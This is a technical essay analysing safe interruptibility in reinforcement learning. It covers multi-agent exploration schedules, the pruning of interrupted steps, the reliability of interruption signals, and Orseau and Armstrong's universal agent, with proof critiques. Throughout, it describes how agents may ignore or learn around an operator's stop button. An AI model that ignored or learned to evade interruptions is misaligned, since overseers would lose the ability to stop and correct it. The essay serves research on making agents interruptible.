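The m-th roots also appear in the version that El Mhamdi and colleagues published at the NIPS conference, and there seems to be no published correction. None of the paper's three reviewers questioned the exponent, though one wrote that the presentation made the appendix harder to check and that they could not be fully confident of the results.

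### The price of a button that agents sometimes ignore

The table compares the schedules when c = c′ = 1. The second column gives the chance of trying a joint action that is neither greedy nor forced for any agent.

| Schedule | Chance at visit n or step t | Tried forever? | ε and 1 − θ after a million visits or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, square roots | 1/(\|A\|·n) | Yes | 0.1% |
| Five agents, fifth roots (published) | 1/(\|A\|·n²) | No | 6.3% |
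| Five agents, tenth roots (repaired) | 1/(\|A\|·n) | Yes | 25% |
| Five agents, logarithm | 1/(\|A\|·(log t)¹⁰) | Yes | 7.2% |

After a million visits to a state, a single agent has ε = 0.001 and θ = 0.999. By then it has ignored the button about 2,000 times. Its base policy has also selected a random action about 2,000 times, but interruptions have suppressed all but about 14.

Each of five agents on the repaired schedule still explores about 25% of the time at that point, and ignores the button about as often. If the operator tries to stop all five at once, the chance that they all obey on a given step is only 24%. Each agent would need 10³⁰ visits to the state to become as obedient as the single agent is after a million. Holding the button down helps a little, since the agents draw again at every step, but a vehicle would still brake on only about three steps out of four.

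The logarithmic schedule makes the five agents more obedient at this stage, but they explore jointly far less often. The chance that all five ignore the button and explore on the same step is about 4 in a trillion, compared with one in a million on the repaired schedule.

Even the repaired schedule explores too slowly to be practical for a large group under constant interruption. In a one-state game with three actions per agent, the expected number of tries of a given non-greedy, unforced action reaches one after 11 steps for a single agent, 4,550 steps for two agents, and about 10¹⁰⁵ steps for five. The guarantee that actions are tried "infinitely often" applies only in the limit, and five agents cannot run long enough to benefit from it.

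### How rare is the worst case?

El Mhamdi and colleagues concede that these rates are very slow, but argue that a faster schedule may be enough in practice. The slow rates have to work even if the operator tries to interrupt all agents at every step, which they say should not happen in practice. A reviewer asked for simulations to show how much better a practical version could be, but the published paper contains none.

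The reply is correct for operators who intervene at random. If the operator leaves the whole group alone on a random tenth of the visits to each state, the agents can do all their exploring on those visits, so θ can be 1 from the start, and ε = c/n^(1/m) decays slowly enough.

Operators seldom intervene at random. A cliff sensor fires every time the robot reaches the edge, and Adam brakes whenever his car is going fast and Bob's is not too close. The agents have to explore in every state, including those where one of them is always interrupted, and in those states that agent routinely faces the worst case.

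The operator often interrupts only some of the agents, which reduces how much the group must explore. If k of the m agents face constant interruption in a state, only those k have to ignore the button, and (m + k)-th roots are enough. Adam's and Bob's cars could use cube roots, because only Adam intervenes. After a million visits, Adam's car would ignore him 1% of the time, compared with 3.2% if both passengers were constantly intervening. If one of five agents were interrupted, it would ignore the button 10% of the time after as many visits.

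El Mhamdi and colleagues also suggest *experience replay*, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, to make up for the extra exploration that interruptions require. The agents would learn more from each rare try, but they couldn't use replay to learn about a joint action they have never taken.

### Can θ rise faster?

Orseau and Armstrong end their paper by asking whether θ could rise to 1 faster without losing the convergence guarantees. For one agent in the worst case, it can if ε falls more slowly, because convergence depends only on the product of ε and 1 − θ. With ε = 1/log n and θ = 1 − 1/n, the sum of these products is still infinite. After a million visits, this agent ignores the button one time in a million instead of one in a thousand, but its base policy still acts at random 7% of the time. Orseau and Armstrong's universal agent similarly explores more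 so that θ can rise faster.

This trade has a limit, because if the sum of 1 − θ over all visits is finite, the agent ignores the button only finitely often, and under constant interruption it eventually stops exploring, whatever ε is. So 1 − θ cannot shrink much faster than 1/n. For m agents that draw separately, the limit is about 1/n^(1/m), which for five agents is still 6.3% after a million visits. To get close to this limit, the agents would have to act at random more than half the time when free to choose.

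A group could avoid most of this problem by sharing its random draws. If one draw determines whether all the agents ignore the button and another determines whether they all explore, Orseau and Armstrong's square roots work for a group of any size. Each of the five agents would then ignore the button 0.1% of the time after a million visits. But all five would ignore it at the same time, and they would need a common source of randomness. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead assume that the operator can interrupt each agent independently.

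Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, object that Orseau and Armstrong's method works only on a slow enough schedule, which designers have to find by experiment. This is unfair to the theory, since both of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules come with proofs that hold for any constants c and c′ in the permitted range, but it is a reasonable practical complaint because the proofs don't indicate how long learning will take. Riedl and Harrison propose a button that always halts the robot and switches its sensors and controls to a simulation, where it keeps acting and earning reward. The robot can then explore without ignoring anyone who presses the button, but the simulation has to match the real world closely. If the task were harder there, the robot could learn to associate the button with worse results.

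A designer can also set θ to 1 once learning is over, since nothing is left to explore. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, where the drones' navigation policy is already trained. Whenever a supervisor overrides the policy, the drone carries out the supervisor's command.

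## Learners that see only their own actions: the failure and the repair

Joint action learners are safe from each other's interruptions, but their tables are often too large to train. Independent learners avoid this problem by keeping entries only for their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that such learners suit cases where an agent cannot tell what the others did, for example because several actions have the same result. The agents adapt to one another, which often works well in practice, though no theorem guarantees that it will.

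When the same action earns a reward on one step and not on the next, an independent learner can only treat the difference as randomness in the environment. If its reward falls because an operator overrode another agent, the learner lowers the value it assigns to its own action. Bob's car would attribute Adam's braking to the large gap between them and learn to tailgate.

### Two agents that should match

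El Mhamdi and colleagues prove the failure with a small game. Agent A chooses a₀ or a₁, and agent B chooses b₀ or b₁. Both earn 1 if the subscripts match and 0 otherwise. Both agents use Q-learning. The game has one state and the discount is 0, so each Q-table entry tracks the average reward for one action. At every step, the operator tries to force A to play a₀ and B to play b₁. Each agent obeys with probability θ, independently of the other, and otherwise follows its ε-greedy base policy.

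Suppose A has just played a₀, so that it earns 1 only if B played b₀. If B's table favours b₁, B plays b₀ only if it ignores the override (probability 1 − θ), explores (probability ε) and happens to pick b₀ (probability 1/2). Therefore

P(a₀ pays) = ε(1 − θ)/2.

A raises its entry for a₀ when the action is rewarded and lowers it when it isn't. The distribution of A's next table therefore depends on θ, which the second condition of dynamic safe interruptibility forbids. That condition must hold for every game and every interruption policy, so this one case shows that independent Q-learners are not dynamically safely interruptible, however much they explore.

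The damage is easier to see if the pair starts from a good equilibrium, with A favouring a₀ and B favouring b₀. Now a₀ pays unless B obeys the override, or explores and picks b₁:

P(a₀ pays) = (1 − θ)(1 − ε/2), and P(a₁ pays) = 1 − (1 − θ)(1 − ε/2).

Let ε be 0.1. Without interruptions, a₀ is rewarded 95% of the time and a₁ 5%. At θ = 0.9, a₀ is rewarded 9.5% of the time and a₁ 90.5%, so A abandons a₀. With this much exploration, a₁ becomes the better choice once θ passes 0.47, which will eventually happen because θ has to rise to 1.

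B keeps favouring b₀ instead of following A to the other equilibrium, because the operator keeps forcing A to play a₀. At θ = 0.9, B's choice of b₀ is still rewarded 90.5% of the time after A has come to favour a₁. Each agent has learned the action that matches what the operator forces the other to play, so their actions usually match when the operator overrides exactly one of them. This earns them about 0.17 per step during the interruptions, against 0.10 if both had stayed with action 0. If the operator then leaves, they match only when one of them happens to explore, whereas staying with action 0 would have earned them nearly 1 per step.

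According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, Claus and Boutilier showed that independent learners in simple games end up playing an equilibrium even if their tables never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues infer that interruptions destroy even this weak convergence. Their theorem concerns a single update, so it does not establish this by itself, but the later course of the matching game supports the inference. As θ approaches 1, A's base policy tends towards a₁ and B's towards b₀, which is not an equilibrium of the uninterrupted game.

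Q-learning is neutral, so neither agent's learning rule causes the failure. A joint action learner in A's place would have separate entries for a₀ with b₀ and a₀ with b₁, but an independent learner averages over B's actions, and θ affects how often B takes each of them. So a group of independent learners can fail even if every member would be safe on its own.

### A signal after every step

El Mhamdi and colleagues repair the failure by also assuming that every agent receives a signal at the end of each step, before updating its table. The signal is 1 if any agent obeyed an override during the step and 0 if none did, and it does not identify the agent or the action. An agent that ignored the button does not set the signal to 1, because its action came from its own base policy. They consider the assumption realistic because the agents already receive a reward and a new state at every step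 and could receive the signal in the same way.

Every agent then skips updating its table on all steps with a signal of 1, which is called *pruning*. The agents still go through those steps and end up wherever the overrides take them. EPFL's *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, a news article from the Swiss university behind the work, compares the method to the memory-wiping flash in *Men in Black*. The comparison is slightly inaccurate because a pruning agent never records the step in the first place.

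The table shows the effect on A in the matching game when B favours b₀ and ε is 0.1.

| θ | a₀ pays, all steps | a₁ pays, all steps | a₀ pays, kept steps | a₁ pays, kept steps | Steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 95% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.95% | 99.05% | 95% | 5% | 0.01% |

On the kept steps, a₀ yields a reward as often as it would without an operator, so A has no reason to leave the equilibrium. The last column shows the drawback.

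### Why the kept steps are unbiased

The theorem is that independent learners have dynamic safe interruptibility if they prune, use a neutral rule and explore enough. Pruning does not invalidate the exploration argument, because that argument relies only on tries in which every agent ignored the button, and these occur infinitely often at the corrected rates.

The rest of the proof depends on a lemma about the kept steps. Given the state, the agent's own action and all the current tables, the chance of any particular reward and next state must not depend on θ. Call a step *free* if no agent obeyed an override during it. Take agent i, which has played aᵢ in state s on a free step, and split the probability according to what the whole group did:

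P(r, s′ | s, aᵢ, Q, free) = Σ P(a | s, aᵢ, Q, free) · P(r, s′ | s, a, Q, free),

where the sum runs over all joint actions a in which agent i plays aᵢ.

The factor for the reward and next state simplifies to P(r, s′ | s, a), as in the proof for joint action learners. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove an equivalent statement as a separate lemma, which says that, given the state and the joint action, the reward and next state carry no further information about whether an override took place. They assume that the state and joint action determine the outcome. The argument also works for random outcomes, as long as the same joint action in the same state has the same outcome probabilities whether or not it was forced.

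The factor for the joint action simplifies too. On a free step, every other agent j drew its action from its own base policy πⱼ, which depends on the state and on j's table. So the probability of the others' actions is the product of the πⱼ(aⱼ | s), and the whole expression becomes

P(r, s′ | s, aᵢ, Q, free) = Σ P(r, s′ | s, a) · Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

with the product taken over all agents except i. θ no longer appears, and the same formula describes a group that nobody interrupts. A neutral rule does not use θ either, so each update on a kept step is independent of it.

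One of the NIPS reviewers of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper doubted the published proof of this lemma. The proof contains the factorisation

P(a, free | s, aᵢ, Q) = P(free | s, aᵢ, Q) · P(a | s, aᵢ, Q, free),

and then moves P(free | s, aᵢ, Q) outside the sum over joint actions. The reviewer argued that this term also has to be conditional on a, and therefore cannot leave the sum.

By the chain rule of probability, the probability that X and Y both happen can be written as either P(Y)·P(X given Y) or P(X)·P(Y given X). If the proof had started with the probability of the joint action, it would have needed the probability of a free step given that action. For example, on the steps of the matching game where A is free, with B favouring b₀ and θ = 0.9, B was certainly free if it played b₀, because the override would have forced b₁, but it was free with a probability of only 0.6% if it played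 b₁. Because this probability depends on the action, the proof could not have dropped the condition on the action in that order.

The proof uses the other order. B is free with probability 0.1, and a free B plays b₀ with probability 0.95, so the probability that B is free and plays b₀ is 0.095. Starting from B's action gives the same result, because B plays b₀ with probability 0.095 and is always free when it does. The factorisation is therefore correct, and the objection fails.

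The published proof has a gap elsewhere. The important claim, that a free step looks like a step in an uninterrupted group, appears in the last line without an argument. The long chain of equalities shows only that the probabilities of all outcomes on free steps add up to the probability of a free step, which is true of any probabilities. The gap is easy to fill because free agents draw their actions from the same base policies in both cases.

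### When discarding data does mislead

Pruning looks very similar to deleting interrupted episodes, which the post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* warned against. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite that post and describe the danger in general terms. If a step counts as interrupted because of where it led, discarding interrupted steps hides that destination from the learner.

Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 1 and half the time to a state worth 0. The operator marks 90% of arrivals in the bad state as interrupted, and the agent discards them. Out of 100 tries, the agent keeps 50 good outcomes and 5 bad ones, so it estimates the action's value at 0.91 instead of 0.5. It would choose this action over a safe one worth 0.7. If the operator marked every arrival in the bad state, the agent would conclude that the state was unreachable.

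This cannot happen in the model, because whether a step is interrupted is settled before the world produces a reward or a next state. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the initiation function depends only on the history before the action, and a fresh random draw at each step determines whether the agent obeys. If an operator reacts to the agent's arrival in a bad state, the override applies to the next step. Pruning removes that step and keeps the arrival, so the agent still learns how often its action leads there. In the post's example, however, the agent deletes the whole episode, including the arrival.

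Designers could easily break this assumption by accident. In a real car, a step may last long enough for a passenger to feel the start of a skid and brake before the step ends. An engineer might also discard the last few seconds before each intervention as a precaution, which would delete the arrivals.

The operator may also react to something that is missing from the state. Suppose the road is icy on 20% of steps, the state does not include ice, and Adam's overrides take effect on 90% of icy steps and on no others. After pruning, only 2.4% of the steps from which Bob's car learns are icy, so the car will badly underestimate the danger. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every agent sees the full state. This assumption fits their own example poorly, because Adam needs the brake there for snow that the designers left out of their model.

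### What pruning costs

If the operator tries to interrupt all m agents at every step, they can learn from a step only if none of them is interrupted, which has probability (1 − θ)ᵐ. At θ = 0.9, two agents learn from 1% of their steps, and five agents from one step in 100,000. As θ rises on the corrected root schedule, the share of usable steps falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. This rate is the same for any number of agents, and a million visits leave about 2,000 steps to learn from.

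Large groups lose most of their data even when interruptions are rare. If 1,000 cars share a road network and each is independently interrupted on 1% of steps, all the cars are uninterrupted at once on only about 4 steps in 100,000.

A reviewer of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper rightly called the pruning mechanism "overly strong". The lemma's proof requires the *other* agents' actions to come from their base policies, but it holds whether agent i chose aᵢ or an operator forced it. An agent could therefore keep the steps on which the operator overrode only that agent. Each agent would need its own signal reporting whether any other agent had obeyed an override, and the surviving share of steps would rise to (1 − θ)ᵐ⁻¹. Two agents at θ = 0.9 would keep 10% of their steps instead of 1%. In a road network, a car could also ignore overrides of cars too far away to affect it, if the designer knew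 which those were.

The same reviewer asked whether learning a model of the interruptions could help, and in the matching game it could. Suppose A knows that θ is 0.9 and that the override always makes B play b₁. A sees that a₀ is rewarded 9.5% of the time. Since a₀ can be rewarded only when B is free, A divides by 0.1 to get 95%, the reward rate when B is free. For a₁, A subtracts the 90% that the override produces and divides the remaining 0.5% by 0.1 to get 5%. A can then learn from every step.

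But the division also multiplies every sampling error by ten, and the method needs an accurate θ. If A believed that θ was 0.8, it would compute 47.5% for a₀ and 52.5% for a₁, and would still abandon the equilibrium. The method also fails the second condition of the formal definition, which applies to individual updates. These would depend on θ even though their average would not.

Pruning also keeps the steps that follow an override, which start from wherever the override took the agents. This does no harm when the learner stores its values in a table, but El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a neural network might overfit the states to which overrides push the agents. They suggest more frequent replay of steps that come long after the last interruption. Selecting steps this way should not bring back the destination bias, because the time since the last interruption is known before the agent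 acts.

### Agents that share no signal

Independent learners also need some communication, though much less than joint action learners, because someone has to send the interruption signal. Cars of different makes may not share a signal. El Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that agents can manage without any communication.

Alexandre Maurer, one of the four authors, was more confident in public. He says in the EPFL article that safe interruptibility can work regardless of how complicated the system is, how many robots it has, or what type of interruption is used. The theorem holds for any number of agents, but only if they can discard nearly all of their data and still learn. It also holds only for interruptions that replace an action and do not depend on the outcome.

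The matching game shows that the simplest learners cannot be safely interruptible without communication. Without a signal, A's update can depend only on its table, its own action and its reward. When B favours b₀, the chance that a₀ is rewarded falls from 95% towards 0 as θ rises. The distribution of A's next table can stay the same for every θ only if A updates in the same way whether or not it was rewarded. Such an agent learns nothing from its reward, so no independent learner of this kind can both learn the game and meet the second condition.

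An unreliable signal may not be enough either. Suppose θ is 0.9 and one in ten of B's overrides goes unreported. Out of every 100 steps, B is free on 10 and overridden without a report on 9. a₀ is rewarded on 9.5 of these 19 steps, exactly half, so A no longer has a reason to prefer it. At θ = 0.99, losing fewer than one report in a hundred has the same effect. The signal has to be more reliable as θ rises and the agents come closer to perfect obedience.

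The agents must also be able to trust the signal. Han and Boyle build on the 2017 result in *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a research agenda about keeping restrictions on a group effective while its agents learn ways around them. They warn that a supervisor cannot rely on the group's reports of who holds authority, because the restricted agents produce those reports. They add that when the agents belong to several organisations, no administrator controls every channel. Both problems would arise if each manufacturer's cars reported their own overrides.

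*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for standard mechanisms that let authorised overseers stop individual agents, and for reliable tracking of the tasks those agents have delegated. It aims to make stopping effective rather than to keep learners from adapting to it, but the tracking records could also supply the signal that pruning needs.

The problem is much smaller if the agents learn in a simulator, where one program can control every vehicle and report every override. Discarding steps also loses little there. In the EPFL article, El Mhamdi suggests training the self-driving shuttle buses of Sion, Switzerland, this way and then installing the trained algorithm in a car that explores very little. The cars would need signals from each other only for any further learning on the road.

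### Guessing at overrides from behaviour

An agent that receives no signal might still infer from the other agents' behaviour when someone has overridden them. No published work from 2018 to 2026 seems to have agents do this and also keep the interruptions from influencing what they learn. Conrad and colleagues list none in their 2026 overview of research on interrupted policies, and their own drone receives information about interruptions as an input. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds that, in particular cases, agents become corrigible when they are uncertain about which game they are playing and how rational the human is. It does not address what agents learn from each other's interruptions.

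The closest related work, *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), studies sabotage in teams where an attacker may control one member. At the start of each episode, every agent receives a hidden type, cooperative or adversarial, and the attacker's policy replaces an adversarial agent's actions. This replacement has the same form as an override. The other agents use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about each agent's type from what they observe, then choose the best actions under those beliefs against the worst possible attacker.

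Li and colleagues prove that these beliefs converge to the true types, and that the resulting policy does at least as well as one that relies only on prior beliefs. In a matrix game, a foraging task and the video game StarCraft II, their agents outperformed earlier methods against several kinds of attack. Their setting is easier than one with interruptions in two ways. An agent's type stays fixed for a whole episode, whereas an operator may step in and out at any time, and during training the agents can use the full state and information about each other. They regard attacks that come and go as a straightforward extension.

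More importantly, their agents try to respond well to the replaced actions, which is the opposite of interruption-blindness. If Bob's car learned this way, it would get better at detecting when Adam was likely to brake and could adapt its driving accordingly.

A learner could instead use such beliefs for pruning, discarding the steps on which another agent was probably overridden. The matching game shows two obstacles. The first is that behaviour alone may not reveal an override, even with unlimited data. With ε = 0.1, a free B that favours b₁ plays it on 95% of steps. A B that favours b₀ also plays b₁ on 95% of steps if the operator keeps trying to override it and θ is 18/19, or about 0.947. If B's preference stays fixed, A sees the same pattern of rewards in both cases. Yet A should switch to a₁ if B favours b₁, and keep a₀ if the operator is overriding B. In a richer world an override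 might be easier to recognise, for instance if it made a car stop more sharply than the car ever would on its own.

Guessing also brings back the bias that the timing assumption excluded. A learns what B did only from its own reward, so any guess about B depends on the outcome of the step. If A treats every b₁ as a sign of an override and discards those steps, then on the remaining steps a₀ is always rewarded and a₁ never is. A will therefore stay with a₀ even if B has freely come to prefer b₁. To avoid this, A would need evidence of the override that does not depend on the step's outcome, such as a light on the roof of an overridden car, but such a light is already a form of communication.

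## A universal agent in every computable deterministic world

The guarantees so far apply to small worlds where a learner sees everything and can always return to any part. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a theorem for a single agent in any deterministic world that a computer program could simulate, including worlds with hidden features and mistakes that can't be undone. In the limit, and on average, the agent still learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

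### Worlds that depend on the whole past

At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. The *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far. In a *history-based environment*, the next observation may depend on the whole history. For example, a door might open only if the agent pressed a switch at step 3 and has not touched it since, even if nothing in the room shows this. The environment is *deterministic* if the history and the next action determine the next observation, and *computable* if some program can calculate that observation.

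Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, studied agents that can learn any computable deterministic environment. They reason that if the universe is computable, the largest class worth considering is all computable environments, including random ones. They left out the random ones to keep the mathematics manageable.

An agent in such a world may be unable to undo a mistake. Suppose a robot's first action takes it through one of two doors, which then lock behind it. Behind the left door it can earn a reward of 1 at every step, and behind the right door at most 0.2. A robot that knows nothing about the doors may well go right, and then it can't go back, whatever it learns. If "optimal" meant earning 1 per step, no agent could be sure of becoming optimal.

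Lattimore and Hutter therefore compare the learner with the best policy *from the situations that the learner gets itself into*. Let h_k be the learner's history before step k. Let V(π | h_k) be the discounted reward that policy π would earn in the true world if it took over at that point, and let π* be the best policy for that world. A learner with policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1,

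V(π* | h_t) − V(π | h_t) → 0 as t grows.

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap vanishes:

(1/t) · Σ [V(π* | h_k) − V(π | h_k)] → 0, summing over k = 1, …, t.

The condition must hold in every environment of the class. The robot behind the right door meets both definitions if it learns to earn 0.2 per step. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time.

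The weak version exists because no policy that always responds to the same history with the same action can be strongly optimal in every computable deterministic world. Suppose "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. A strongly optimal policy must at some point stop trying long runs of "down", because each run loses reward. But in another computable world, which looks identical up to that point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step, and the policy never gets it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, later constructed an agent that is strongly optimal when its planning horizon is bounded. This does not contradict the earlier proof, because their agent explores at random. The chance of starting a long run of "down" can then shrink towards 0, and the expected loss of reward with it, while such runs still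 keep occurring.

### The formal definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong build their definition on this comparison. Write INT(π) for the policy that results when an operator interrupts an agent with base policy π, as in the override scheme. The base policy is *weakly safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence of θ rising to 1 makes

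(1/t) · Σ [V(π* | h_k) − V(π | h_k)] → 0

with probability 1, where INT(π) produces the histories h_k. The strong version requires the gap itself to vanish.

The interrupted agent generates the history, but both values in the formula assume that the overrides stop at step k. Reward that the agent loses during an interruption therefore does not count against it. If the operator pushes the robot through the wrong door, that does not count against it either, because both policies then start from behind that door. The reward maximiser in the two-state world fails even the weak version, because the gap between its two values never shrinks.

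The definition also covers an operator who never intervenes. In that case INT(π) is π, and the condition reduces to weak asymptotic optimality. So an agent that cannot learn every world in the class on its own cannot be safely interruptible there either, which rules out AIXI, the best-known universal agent.

### Why AIXI does not qualify

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI as an ideal learner for computable worlds. Its *prior* gives every computable environment ν an initial weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes ν. Simpler worlds therefore start with more weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the current weights.

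No other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says AIXI is optimal in precisely this sense, and adds that it does not get the highest reward in every world. Hutter acknowledges in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it.

The obstacle to safe interruptibility is that AIXI explores only while it expects exploration to increase its reward. Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. According to Lattimore and Hutter, his proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over the class of computable deterministic environments.

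*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example, the *dogmatic prior*. It puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a given policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. While the agent follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this belief. With the paper's parameter ε set to 0.1, the belief has a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so a deviation has an expected value of at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. As long as the agent expects more than 0.1 from the policy, it will never deviate, even if another action would give the maximum reward at every step.

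Given such results, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of prior. Extra exploration can fix this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Orseau and Armstrong instead start from an agent with built-in exploration.

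### An agent that works down a list

Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … of all computable deterministic environments. At an ordinary step, it finds the first environment on the list that fits its entire history and takes the best action for that environment. But at each step t it also has a 1/t chance of starting a *burst* of exploration, during which it acts uniformly at random for log t steps.

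Suppose the true world is number 1,000 on the list. No observation can contradict it, so the agent never moves past number 1,000 and changes its model at most 999 times. However, it could get stuck on an earlier model that is wrong but fits everything it sees. In the up-and-down example, it could settle on the model in which "down" never gives a reward.

The bursts prevent this. Isolated random actions would not be enough, because some facts about a world may show up only after ten "downs" in a row, or a hundred. Since the agent does not know how long a run it will need, the bursts have to keep getting longer. They also have to be rare enough that the agent spends nearly all its time using what it has learned.

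Lattimore and Hutter prove that this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with the usual discount γ. They also show that no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), a discount that makes the agent look further ahead as it ages. By the argument about the absent operator, no policy can be safely interruptible under that discount either.

### Two changes to the agent

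Orseau and Armstrong's more important change is to start bursts more often, with probability √(t+1) − √t, which is about 1/(2√t). This lets θ rise faster. To refute a wrong model, the agent may need a run of τ particular actions, and if the operator tries to override every step, the agent has to ignore the button τ times in succession. At step t, the chance that a burst starts and gets through is proportional to

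(chance that a burst starts) · (1 − θ)^τ.

The sum of these chances over time must be infinite for every τ, because the agent does not know in advance how long a run it will need. With bursts at rate 1/t and 1 − θ = 1/log t, the terms are 1/(t·(log t)^τ), and their sum is finite for every τ above 1. Orseau and Armstrong say that the original agent would need θ = 1 − 1/log log t, which they call unsatisfyingly slow. With that schedule the terms are 1/(t·(log log t)^τ), and their sum is infinite. Orseau and Armstrong give no proof for this slower schedule, and the calculation assumes that the opportunities to refute the model are spread evenly over time.

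When bursts occur at a rate of about 1/(2√t), θ = 1 − 1/log(t+1) approaches 1 slowly enough, because any fixed power of log t grows far more slowly than √t. The table compares the two versions, using natural logarithms.

| | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a burst starts at step t | 1/t | about 1/(2√t) |
| Bursts in the first million steps | about 14 | about 1,000 |
| Steps spent exploring by then | about 95 | about 12,000 |
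| Chance of ignoring the button, 1 − θ | 1/log log t | 1/log(t+1) |
| The same at step one million | 38% | 7.2% |

The original agent would need about 10^434,000 steps to ignore the button only 7.2% of the time. The modified agent is still slow by practical standards, needing about 10^43 steps to reach 1%.

More exploration could not speed this up much. If 1 − θ were 1/√t, the sum of (1 − θ)³ would be finite, so under constant interruption the agent would act freely for three steps in a row only finitely often, however much it explored. For the theorem to cover runs of every length, 1 − θ has to shrink more slowly than any fixed power of 1/t. A learner with a table of values can let 1 − θ shrink faster because it needs only one free step at a time.

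The other change affects what the agent does between bursts. The original agent switches to a new model as soon as an observation contradicts the old one. The modified agent keeps following the old model's policy until the next exploration step. Orseau and Armstrong introduce this change to simplify one part of the proof, and expect the theorem to hold without it. The total delay is finite because the agent changes its model only finitely many times, but it can be large. At step one million, the agent may spend another 2,000 steps on average following a plan that has already failed.

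### The proof: exploiting what the agent knows

The agent's position on the list can only move forward and never passes the true world, so it stops moving after finitely many steps. Call the model where it stops the *final model*, and the best policy for that model π̄. The final model may be wrong. The proof has to show that acting on it is nevertheless good enough, and that the agent acts on it most of the time. It therefore splits the gap in two:

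V(π* | h_k) − V(π | h_k) = [V(π* | h_k) − V(π̄ | h_k)] + [V(π̄ | h_k) − V(π | h_k)].

Orseau and Armstrong call the averages of these brackets the exploration term and the exploitation term. Both have to go to 0.

The *approximation lemma* applies to both. Let H(ε) be the smallest number of steps k for which γᵏ/(1 − γ) is at most ε. The discounted reward the agent can earn after that many steps totals at most ε. So if two plans, or the same plan in two worlds, produce the same history for H(ε) steps, their values differ by at most ε. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, H(ε) is 5.

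For the exploitation term, the proof compares the agent's base policy π with π̄. The two policies differ only when the agent explores, so their values can differ noticeably only during a burst or shortly before one. Orseau and Armstrong take "shortly before" to mean within t^(1/8) steps. The first million steps contain about 1,000 bursts. Each burst lasts at most 14 steps, and at most 6 steps count as shortly before it, so less than 2% of the steps are affected. This share goes to 0 as t grows, and at all other steps the two values converge.

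Keeping the policy fixed between bursts helps here. The values in the definition describe a future without overrides, but the operator may so far have prevented the agent from ever carrying out its plan. Once free, the agent might immediately see something that contradicts the final model. The original agent would then switch to another plan, so π and π̄ would differ even without exploration. The modified agent keeps following π̄ until its next exploration step.

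The published argument has a small gap here. It shows that the affected share is probably tiny at any late step t, with a chance of failure of roughly 2/t^(1/8), and then concludes that the share vanishes with probability 1. That does not follow directly, because these chances have an infinite sum. Lattimore and Hutter's proof fills the gap by checking only at t = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of failure at those steps have a finite sum, and because the number of affected steps never decreases, the share between two checks is at most twice the share at the later one.

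### The proof: refuting a costly mistake

The exploration term needs a different argument, because the final model might be badly wrong. By the *separation lemma*, the agent can always test for a mistake that would lose it much reward. Let ν be a wrong model that fits the history so far, and suppose that following ν's best plan in the true world earns over ε less than π* would. Then following at least one of ν's best plan and the true best plan will produce observations that contradict ν within H(ε/2) steps.

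To see why, suppose first that ν overestimates the value of its plan by more than ε/2. By the approximation lemma, the predicted and real histories must differ within H(ε/2) steps, so following ν's plan reveals the error. Now suppose that ν does not overestimate the value of its plan by more than ε/2. Then the true best plan earns over ε/2 more than ν predicts for ν's plan. Since ν predicts that no plan does better than ν's plan, it underestimates the value of the true best plan by more than ε/2, and following the true best plan reveals the error.

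For example, let γ be 0.5, so values range from 0 to 2. The model ranks the north door best and correctly values it at 1. The south door is actually worth 2, but the model must value it at 1 or less because it ranks the north door best. Histories that agree for two steps can differ in value by at most 0.5, so a robot that follows the best plan through the south door will see something the model didn't predict within two steps.

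In their version of the lemma, Lattimore and Hutter mistakenly claimed that following the true best plan would always refute the model. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by accounting for models that are wrong only about their own plan. Those errors are usually easier to correct, even for an interrupted agent, which has to ignore a few overrides in a row while doing what it already intends to do. A model that underrates the best plan is harder to refute, because the agent has to take the right actions by chance.

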